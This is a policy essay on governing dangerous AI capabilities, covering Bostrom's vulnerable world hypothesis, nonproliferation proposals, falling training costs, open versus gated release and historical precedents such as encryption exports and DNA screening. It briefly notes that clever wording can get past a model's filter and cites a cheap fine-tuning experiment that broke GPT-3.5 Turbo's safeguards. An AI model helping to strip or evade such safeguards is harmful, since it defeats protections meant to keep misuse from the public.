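The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have mostly drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been drawn.

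Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass, without fissile material. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but he could hardly have persuaded them without telling them why. If a government had believed him and closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out.

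The argument has four steps:

1. If people keep inventing, they will at some point discover something this destructive and this easy to use.
2. A few people would use it to destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves.
3. Governments cannot now reliably stop all such people in advance, or make every other government do so.
4. Civilisation will therefore almost certainly suffer devastation unless policing and global coordination become far stronger.

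Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

Milder remedies would not be enough. Even halving the number of these people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a sufficiently destructive weapon needs very few users. Secrecy lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery. Bostrom therefore imagines a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer seems to be preparing an attack. Bostrom estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would have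 to take part, since an attacker could work from any that refused.

Bostrom does not say that anyone should build this system now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and holds that the case for surveillance is only as strong as the chance that it is. One reader, discussing *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom's argument, complained that critics often miss this. According to that reader, Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a biological weapon so powerful that a single use could kill billions.

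### Surveillance and the risk of tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges the danger that a government with this much power could make itself impossible to remove. A dictator could spot every conspirator, and an intolerant majority could find everyone who lived differently. If bad rulers took over a world government, no other country would be left to show that people could live better.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that totalitarian government could create some of the people surveillance is supposed to catch. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If oppression turns even a few people against humanity, surveillance could stop more attacks but also give more people a reason to attempt them. But a novel is weak evidence about real attackers, and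 both Aum Shinrikyo and Anders Breivik came from free countries.

Ćirković would rather begin by mapping which possible technologies are dangerous, so that governments could steer research away from them. This would be cheaper and less frightening, but the map, like a database of dangerous DNA sequences, would also interest attackers.

Bostrom's main reply to people who would rather wait is that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and a dangerous discovery might come with little warning. But acting early means building the system when the evidence for it is weakest. It also means trusting governments to dismantle the system if the danger never comes, and few governments give up such powers readily.

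Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom on the unilateralist's curse, would instead try to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential Technology Development*, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Bostrom supports this principle, but thinks it cannot solve the problem when protection is much harder to invent than the weapon.

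Sandberg also found that earlier bans on technologies tended to work when the technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it. Most countries banned human cloning easily because demand was low. Bans tended to fail when people badly wanted something they could make cheaply in a small space, such as recreational drugs. AI fits both descriptions, because training a leading model takes a data centre that a satellite can photograph, but the finished model fits on a disk that a thief can carry away.

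### Nonproliferation for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a much less drastic proposal than Bostrom's necklace. It aims to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small rogue states with the methods governments already use against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

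One argument for restricting dangerous AI capabilities starts from the offence-defence balance. On this view, everyone should have a technology that helps defenders more than attackers, but governments should limit the spread of one that helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. The argument leaves open what to do when a technology helps attackers more but the harm stays local.

They think AI favours attackers in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. A virus can copy itself while researchers look for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Power and water companies may run flawed software for years because they cannot shut down to install a patch, or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Someone who took over enough digital thermostats could switch them on and off together and burn out transformers that take years to replace.

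At present only experts can carry out such attacks, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to supply much of the missing skill. They would restrict access at three points:

- **Chips.** Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and the authorities would track every resale. Inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said. A chip could also work out roughly where it was from signal delays and switch itself off in a forbidden country.
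- **Model weights.** Companies would guard these against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to keep them from a rival superpower, because that could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies.
- **Users.** AI companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, as DNA suppliers do with dangerous orders.

They focus on chips because a model's performance has a correlation of more than 95% with the computing power used to train it. They also expect rival powers to cooperate, since none of them gains from arming terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium for the same reason.

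Hendrycks and colleagues propose a middle position in which several powerful states keep advanced AI and cooperate to deny it to everyone they consider dangerous. They oppose one government trying to monopolise the technology, arguing that rivals could see such a project from space and might attack it before it succeeded.

### Toner's reply and the falling cost of a capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the premises: that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

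The best models at any given moment are generally those trained with the most computing power, but over time developers need less and less of it to reach the same level. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains the most advanced models, which takes a vast number of chips. They are much less useful against someone who wants to hack a power grid, because that person needs only a fixed capability, meaning a model good enough for the job.

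Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to create when it first appears, and that the cost then falls threefold every year. It will reach $1 million, a thousandth of the original cost, after

log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3 years

If the cost falls tenfold every year, this takes only three years. The figures in the table are made up, but they show how quickly the number of possible owners can grow.

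| Cost of the same capability | Who could probably afford it | Years, if the cost falls threefold a year | Years, if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | A few companies and states | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | Many large companies | 2.1 | 1 |
| $1 million | A small company or a rich cult | 6.3 | 3 |
| $10,000 | Many individuals | 10.5 | 5 |

A threefold fall in training costs each year is plausible. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an image recognition program that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy on a standard test in 2017. By 2021, training to the same accuracy cost $5, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

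Export controls that made the capability ten times as expensive for terrorists would delay them by about 2.1 years if its cost fell to a third each year, or by one year if it fell to a tenth. After that, they would pay what they would have paid at the start without the controls. An open-weight release or a theft would make the wait much shorter, because whoever obtained the model would not have to pay for training.

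Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent AI controls would likewise expand from a few data centres to thousands of companies and eventually to home computers. They would become more intrusive while catching a smaller share of the people they were meant to stop.

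Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer to build defences. Governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-driven attacks, and developers could use the best models to improve security software before attackers had anything similar. Against biological attacks, she suggests DNA screening, vaccines that work against many related viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She also supports modest delays before new capabilities become freely available. Testing models early would also lengthen the buffer, by alerting defenders to new capabilities sooner.

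Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that time helps only if a defence exists. A company can fix a flaw in its software within weeks, but nobody can promise a vaccine against an unknown virus in half a year. Toner admits that her plan might fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Someone might also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

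When Toner has questioned people who call for nonproliferation, she has found that many want a delay of only a year or two. That is close to her own view, so part of this dispute is about the word "nonproliferation".

### Whether the leaders can protect everyone else

Cheaper training also helps the companies that are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, from a *performance effect*, which gives each developer a better model for the same money. Leading companies therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, and they may have stronger models by the time others catch up.

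In principle they could use that lead to protect everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can. This should work best where defenders can remove every weakness an attacker could exploit. If the strongest model finds every flaw in a program that a weaker one could find, and the owner fixes them all, an attacker with the weaker model has none left to exploit. Defense is harder in biology because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a very good model may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

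Large developers' lead over smaller ones may also shrink. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, more computing power could hardly improve them, and smaller developers had time to catch up. Even when smaller developers catch up, a large company can run many more copies of its model than an individual can.

Defending other people also requires their permission. A company cannot protect a hospital's network without access to it, and protecting people from AI-written manipulation might mean reading their private messages. People could strongly resist that, as the European dispute over message scanning shows.

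### What it costs to keep enforcing a limit

In August 2026, Sytsma built for RAND an economic model of the problem of falling costs. In the model, people or organisations acquire a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, the number who want it grows further beyond the number the authorities are willing to allow, even if no law changes. The authorities have to enforce that limit, and control ends if enforcement becomes more work than they can sustain.

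Falling costs alone do not guarantee this outcome. Sytsma finds that control fails only if three conditions hold together, and that policy can influence two of them. Governments can make the capability more expensive to acquire, which mostly affects people who were barely willing to pay for it, since a determined state will probably pay anyway. Governments can also choose enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of people to watch grows.

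The cost of enforcement can depend heavily on the method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the number of people inspectors have to watch triples every year. If each person costs the same to watch, the budget has to grow 243-fold in five years (3^5). If the total cost rises only with the square root of that number, the budget has to grow about 16-fold. The cost of inspecting every laboratory is likely to follow the first pattern. The cost of screening orders at a few suppliers may come closer to the second, because one computer system can check many customers.

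This model is stylised and cannot be used to predict when a particular AI control will fail, but it strengthens Toner's case against relying on permanent restriction, because a rule can weaken every year even if the government leaves it unchanged.

### The case for wide release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restriction than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation makes a society brittle. If its safety depends on keeping models secret, one leak can undo years of work. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model can endanger thousands of products, much as computer worms once spread between Windows machines. They want governments to strengthen many separate defences close to where harm would occur. An email filter, for example, can block a fraudulent message no matter which person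 or AI model wrote it.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives resilience similar importance, but as a core part of how a country competes in AI. Resilience does not require open weights, though, and a government could build these defences while also restricting the most dangerous models.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues for wide release on the grounds that far more people work to protect computers than to break into them, and a short list of approved users leaves out most of the defenders. This is a good argument when one defender's work protects many others, as a programmer's patch can protect everyone who uses a program. It is weaker for ten thousand hospitals that each guard their own network, because securing one hospital does much less to protect the others, and an attacker can choose the weakest.

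Withholding a model may also delay defenders more than attackers. A hospital will obey the rules and wait, while a criminal may steal the model or use a foreign one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives each party its own random waiting time for a withheld model, which an open release cuts to zero. The effect of an open release then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from earlier access. The analysis leaves out some important possibilities, such as attackers learning from one another. An open release also may not help a hospital at once if its staff need a year to put the model to use.

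Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to the concentration of AI in private hands. A company that controls the best models can decide which businesses, scientists and governments may use them, although nobody elected it. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that the government could lose much of its power over an AI provider that became too big to fail, but also that having many providers would make access to powerful AI harder to control.

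Giving the state control over access does not remove the worry about gatekeepers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use these models, on national security grounds and on terms the public cannot see. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models from bad actors could draw money and political attention away from patching and better infrastructure. Even if money remains available, officials who have just restricted a model may feel less urgency about old software in a water plant.

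Advocates of restriction can answer that a legislature can still regulate a powerful company but cannot recall released weights, and that few people could afford to run a large model at scale anyway. These replies show that wide release is a limited remedy for private power, but they leave open whether anyone is holding the companies to account now.

### When attacks become cheap

The hardest problem for supporters of wide release is that an attack may become far cheaper than the defence against it. Suppose an attacker can build a weapon for $50,000 and use it against any of 10,000 towns, and that protecting each town costs $1 million. Protecting them all costs $10 billion, 200,000 times what the attacker spends, and any town that cannot afford protection remains exposed. If AI makes the weapon cheaper every year while walls, air filters and guards cost as much as before, the defenders' disadvantage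 keeps growing.

Under those conditions, thousands of separate defenders would probably fail, and frightened voters might demand the surveillance that wide release was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who fears tyranny could therefore support early restrictions to avoid much harsher ones later.

The comparison is very different if people can share a defence. A patch or a vaccine is expensive to develop, but supplying it to each additional town then costs very little. Resilience is therefore more convincing against threats that a shared defence can address than against those each place has to defend against separately.

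The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspection are no longer sufficient, because no company can monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer. It draws instead on the economics of pollution, where the usual remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. A developer who had to pay for the harm a model caused might be more careful about releasing it. But the worst attacks could cost more than any company owns, so liability would deter developers less than it should.

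### The facts in dispute

Much of this argument depends on predictions, including how fast AI will progress. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international agreements. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), they claimed in their letter that the companies were close to automating such research completely. If so, the cost of a fixed capability could fall much faster than threefold a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Both predictions could come true, which would be especially bad for defenders, because a criminal could switch to a new model in an afternoon while a hospital would still need months to replace its software.

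People also disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders, often because they have different attacks in mind. Owners can fix flaws in their software, although in 2026 AI found flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that most known cyberattacks have achieved less than strategists expected, and expects AI to change this mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. That shortage limits defenders too, so AI could help both sides. Engineered biological viruses seem harder to defend against, because treatments take so long to develop and test.

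Trust in gatekeepers is partly a matter of values, since some people would rather face a criminal than an overbearing state, but it also depends on things researchers could measure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls for records of how often AI services refuse legitimate security work, how long fixes take to reach users and how cheaply someone can strip a model of its safeguards. If a gatekeeper published these figures, its critics and supporters could argue from them instead of from its reputation.

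The severity of the worst misuse may matter most. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. They have less basis for saying how bad it would be. A kind of attack with a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people would cause 100 deaths a year on average. One with a 0.01% chance of killing 100 million would cause 10,000, although it is a hundred times less likely. Society can also learn from an attack it survives, as it did after WannaCry, but it may not get the chance after an engineered pandemic. Someone can therefore consistently support both wide release of AI tools that find software flaws and strict limits on those that help design biological viruses.

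## What made middle positions last or fail, and what this means for AI

Setting different limits for different AI capabilities helps only if the limits hold. Of the earlier arrangements that have ended, the shortest lasted eight years and the longest about 250. In the table, "cost of copying" means what an outsider needed to get the restricted thing anyway.

| Case | What was restricted | Cost of copying | Visibility of violations | Gatekeeper and its interests | How long it lasted | What ended or replaced it |
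|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English printing | Who could print, and which books | A press, type and trained workers | Presses were easy to find, anonymous authors were not | A guild that profited from its monopoly, and royal licensers | 1557–1695, with breaks | Punishment after publication |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Manufacture, ownership and use in fighting | A skilled smith | High, since neighbours knew who had a gun | Lords and villages, which both wanted peace | About 250 years | Foreign rivals with modern weapons |
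| US National Firearms Act | Machine guns, silencers, short rifles and others | Low for illegal conversion devices | Low until police recovered the weapon | A federal government that had stopped defending the rule by 2026 | 92 years for silencers and short rifles, continuing for machine guns | A tax cut to zero, then a court ruling |
| Australian gun permits | Rapid-firing guns most strictly | Moderate, and falling with 3D printing | Moderate | State licensing offices, under pressure mainly after massacres | Since 1996 | Still in force, tightened from 2025 |
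| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material and bombs | A large industrial programme | High for big plants, lower for small ones | Inspectors, and nuclear-armed states that keep their own bombs | Since 1970 | Still in force, under strain |
| Encryption exports | Keys longer than 40 bits | Almost nothing | Very low | A government that wanted to read foreign messages | 1992–2000 | Near-free export |
| GPS accuracy | The precise signal | One ground station | None to detect, since corrections were legal | A military that wanted an advantage | About 9 years | Jamming in chosen regions |
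| Bomb ingredients in the EU | Sales of certain chemicals | Low, since the recipes are public | Moderate, if sellers are alert | Shops that gain nothing from checking | Current rules since 2021 | Still in force |
| Synthetic DNA | Orders for dangerous sequences | About $100,000 for horsepox | Only the supplier sees the order | Companies that pay for the checks | Voluntary US guidance since 2010 | A condition of US research funding from 2027 |

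How long an arrangement lasted is a crude measure of its success, because English licensing lasted so long while letting through much of what the Crown wanted to stop. The oldest arrangements also benefited from slow technological change. A press of 1690 worked much like one of 1560, whereas the price of a machine that could break DES fell from an estimated $20 million to less than $250,000 in 21 years. AI is changing faster still, so a rule that lasted for decades in an earlier case might last only a few years for AI.

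### Why arrangements failed

Copying weakened restrictions most when the restricted thing was information. Volunteers exported PGP by scanning a book, and files for a printable pistol stayed online regardless of court rulings. Model weights are just as hard to recall once released, and a licence that forbids harmful uses is a poor substitute for not releasing them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although Meta's licence prohibited it.

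Gatekeepers also lost control when people could go to another supplier. Foreign companies sold the strong ciphers that American ones could not export, and Irish bombers used American dynamite that British licensing did not cover. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects the same to happen with AI if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using banned AI tools. Those employees were breaking an employer's rule rather than a law, so the survey is weak evidence about criminals. It is better evidence that ordinary users will get around restrictions that hinder their work.

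Other rules weakened because a number in them stayed the same. Inflation wore away the $200 tax on machine guns, and cheaper computers made 56-bit keys useless. The EU's AI Act has a number of this kind. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After three years, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would need only

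10^25 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^23

This is less than a twentieth of the threshold. The EU can revise its number, but it may not, just as Congress never revised the tax although it could have.

A gatekeeper's own interests can distort its decisions. The Stationers' Company cared more about pirated titles than sedition, and the nuclear exporters exempted India from their main rule after American lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as both selling the strongest tools and helping to decide which defenders get them. A gatekeeper that loses money on every check is not much safer, since DNA companies that screen orders must compete with companies that don't.

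Restricted capabilities have also leaked from the people trusted to guard them. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company's subcontractor, and the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools. North Korea, one of the countries the gatekeepers most wanted to exclude, benefited from both leaks.

Finally, arbitrary decisions turned people against controls they might otherwise have accepted. Vague rules helped turn the Commons against book licensing in 1695 and American judges against encryption licensing in 1999. The export order of June 2026 had a similar effect abroad. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

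### What helped arrangements last

Gatekeepers could control a technology more easily when it depended on a scarce input. Nuclear bombs require fissile material, and the closed American registry has kept lawful machine guns rare and expensive. For AI, the input usually proposed for control is advanced chips, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient methods are making that control less effective.

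Chip smuggling does more to help people run existing AI models than to help them train new leading ones. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or a twentieth of the 100,000 or so in a leading training cluster in 2026. But the developer of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips, and the smuggled chips would be enough for about 80 such groups. Chip controls can therefore hinder the training of new leading models long after they have stopped preventing people from running existing ones.

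It also helped when violations were easy to recognise. In a Tokugawa village, people knew who was supposed to have a gun. The international plan of 1946 would have banned national enrichment plants, so building one would have been a clear violation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits such plants, and governments have argued about Iran's intentions for more than 20 years.

People kept to limits more readily when they got something in return and stood to lose it if they broke the rules. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the gunsmiths of Nagahama received their stipend.

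Governments could leave most people alone by punishing offences after they happened. English printers after 1695 needed no licence but could go to prison for what they printed, and Britain's law of 1883 left quarries free to use dynamite while punishing anyone who had explosives without a lawful purpose. This approach works when the authorities can find the culprit and society can survive the first offence. Gomes notes that liability gives companies a reason to be careful with AI models they have modified, but does little about misuse by people who are not running a business.

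Long-lived arrangements also needed someone to repair them. Congress rewrote the firearms law in 1968 after the Supreme Court found a serious defect in it, and Australia tightened its rules after the Bondi attack. By contrast, the American programme against chemical terrorism ended in 2023 because one objection in the Senate held up its renewal.

### A timed head start for defenders

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. The closest precedent is the two months between Microsoft's patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited and the WannaCry attack. But Microsoft had only one flaw to fix and could send the patch to all its customers. A new AI model can find thousands of flaws, many of them in software that volunteers maintain, and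 the next model will find more.

The value of a head start therefore depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose attackers catch up after six and a half months, in line with Epoch AI's October estimate for open-weight models. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every month, about 1% are still open when the attackers catch up. If fixing half takes three months, 22% are still open, and if it takes a year, 69% are. The record for open-source software so far looks closest to the one-year case.

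Giving more organisations access to the model will not speed up repairs if they lack the staff to use it. An article in Lawfare argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services through its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* programme. A small water company will probably benefit more from the training and support than from the access.

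Theft or a better open-weight model could end a head start early. Giving each new open-weight model the same tests as the closed ones would provide the best warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 in July. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 did not run its own code through any of them, while the most capable closed models succeeded on 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. If an open-weight model matches the closed models' results while most of the serious flaws remain unpatched, the head start has failed.

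### Vetted access to particular functions

Australia's graded gun permits are the closest parallel to this approach, in which most people get the ordinary functions and those with a good reason can apply for the more dangerous ones. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes something similar for AI security tools. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely and control the distribution of medium-risk ones so that certain defenders get them first.

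An AI model has all its functions at once, and often only a filter keeps users away from some of them. A user may get past the filter by wording a request cleverly, but a gun owner cannot turn a rifle into a machine gun that way. A request to find flaws in a program may come from the program's owner or from a thief, so the gatekeeper has to judge the person making it. The gatekeeper will know very little about most applicants but, unlike a gun licensing office, can watch what they do with the model afterwards.

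Selecting users can also leave out the people who most need protection. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between well-funded organisations and everyone else. Aisle has its own products to sell, but the early lists of users partly support her argument. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that Anthropic's launch partners were mostly large technology firms, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. It adds that AI companies don't see classified intelligence on attackers' targets when they choose users.

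A government could supply that intelligence but might also use the list to reward its friends. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would limit favouritism by either kind of gatekeeper. American encryption licensing did not reliably provide any of these safeguards.

The lists also do not grow steadily. OpenAI was offering thousands of people vetted access in April, but in November it initially limited its newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Each stronger model may restart the process. The arrangement is failing if approved accounts keep turning up in attacks, or if honest applicants wait so long that attackers get an equivalent model first.

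### Hosted access without released weights

With hosted access, people use a model over the internet but never receive a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens some rooms in a building. The developer can limit what each person does, watch for abuse and withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous. As Pilz and colleagues point out, a developer that releases the weights gives up this control.

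Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model is a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot without the code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute had a complete chatbot.

GPS works in a similar way, since its users receive a signal but never control a satellite. But the United States had to degrade the civilian signal for everyone, whereas an AI company can cut off a single account. Unlike GPS, a hosted AI model can be distilled by rivals, who train their own models on its answers. Some AI companies also let customers retrain a hosted model. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to break its safeguards. That model is now obsolete, and a company can inspect the examples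 that customers submit, but it has to guard every route by which outsiders could copy or alter its model.

Some people worry that hosting concentrates power. Shevlane replies that releasing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Wide access may also help the powerful most, since owning handcuffs, for example, does not give someone the power of arrest. Shevlane makes a good point about who sets the rules but undervalues the security of having a copy that nobody can switch off. Anthropic's customers lacked that security in June.

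Shevlane also suggests a central service that would host models from many developers and have experts decide who may use what. This would separate decisions about access from sales, but it would also give thieves a single, especially valuable target. Hosted access is failing if copies of restricted functions appear elsewhere within weeks, or if customers move their most important work to models they can download.

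### Checks on the inputs that turn output into harm

Screening DNA orders is an existing example of this approach. A virus design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the virus, so a supplier can stop an attack by refusing the order, whichever AI model the attacker used. Screening therefore keeps some of its value after a dangerous model has spread.

The closest thing cyberattacks have to an ingredient like DNA is computing power. Few people own 64 advanced chips, so most users of a model like Kimi K3 will rent them from a cloud company that can check identities and keep records. Chatham House recommends verifying who uses powerful systems through the cloud and limiting the computing power used for training.

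This choke point weakens quickly for any given level of AI capability. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in just under two years, according to a figure Gomes cites. Smaller models already run on home computers. Benchtop DNA synthesisers could weaken biological screening in the same way, though probably more slowly.

Governments can test these checks cheaply by sending suppliers disguised orders, as researchers have already done with DNA companies. They could also try to rent computing power under false names. The arrangement is failing if the share of these attempts that succeed rises from year to year, or if buyers move to suppliers that do not check.

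### Licensed developers with guaranteed access for others

The most ambitious proposal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few developers would build the most capable models under outside inspection, and everyone else would have a right to use them. Gomes wants an international body with a role like that of the IAEA's nuclear inspectors.

IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI inspectors would have to see what a company does inside its data centres. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing and deploying frontier models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests some limits that auditors could measure. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and publish nearly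 all the code and results of that research. That would leave at most 5% for other work, including making models more capable. Auditors would mostly measure computing power instead of judging intentions. Avoiding such judgments was also the attraction of the 1946 plan for nuclear plants.

Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk, such as a chance of existential catastrophe below 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. Their example is also very permissive, since a 1% monthly risk means a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12).

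Guaranteed access to hosted AI would avoid one weakness of the nuclear bargain, because using a model does not bring a country close to building one. But a country that relies on such access has nothing left if the supplier cuts it off. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate guarantees like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks its word. They also advise keeping two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and an open-weight model on domestic computers. They estimate that this domestic capacity would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than developing a leading model.

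Smaller countries would have little bargaining power if they negotiated separately. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries cannot match the United States or China individually but can preserve real choices by acting together.

A guarantee is more credible if the supplier cannot easily break it. The United States made its promise not to degrade the GPS signal more convincing by ordering satellites that could not do so. An AI supplier could let an ally hold a copy of its model in a guarded data centre and run it if the supplier withdrew access without an agreed reason. Every copy would give thieves another target, so this could work for a few close allies but not for a hundred countries.

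An unlicensed developer abroad could undermine the scheme, and licence holders could too if they used the rules to keep out competitors. Established printers could do this when the law capped the number of printers at twenty. Warning signs would include companies delaying inspections, qualified newcomers failing to get licences, and customers paying for expensive duplicate systems, as Europe did with Galileo, its alternative to GPS.

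### Combining the arrangements in sequence

These arrangements could follow one another as a capability becomes less dangerous. Government testers and the maintainers of the most important software might get a new model first, followed by vetted defenders and then the public through a hosted service. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers like these, in which developers release weights only after showing that they can manage the risks.

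Several arrangements could also operate at once. If three independent checks each stopped 70% of attackers, only 2.7% would get past all of them (0.3³). But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer avoids both vetting and hosting, so the share who get through could be much higher among those who plan ahead.

Someone also has to decide when to move to the next stage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms and environmental treaties and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies can spend the last months preparing to race ahead. Expert judgement may track the danger better, but it gives governments more to argue about. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries could also withdraw in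 extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built leading AI data centre took to construct.

Finke writes about limits on training, but access rules need the same decision. A sensible default would depend on whether a step can be reversed. Because a gatekeeper can narrow hosted access again, that access could widen on a set date unless the gatekeeper published a reason for delay. Weights should stay private until there is good evidence that releasing them is safe.

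### If capabilities outrun defences

All of this may break down if new capabilities arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Suppose defenders need 11 months to adapt to each new level of capability, and attackers get it after six and a half months. Defenders are exposed for four and a half months each time. If a new level appears once a year, they have seven and a half months of safety between these periods. If one appears every four months, the periods overlap and the exposure becomes continuous.

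OpenAI seems to expect a gate of this kind to fail eventually. Its cybersecurity action plan of April 2026 starts from the premise that advanced cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski also accept that restrictions may eventually fail, but point out that they fail slowly, and that a delay of months can matter a great deal while capabilities are growing fast.

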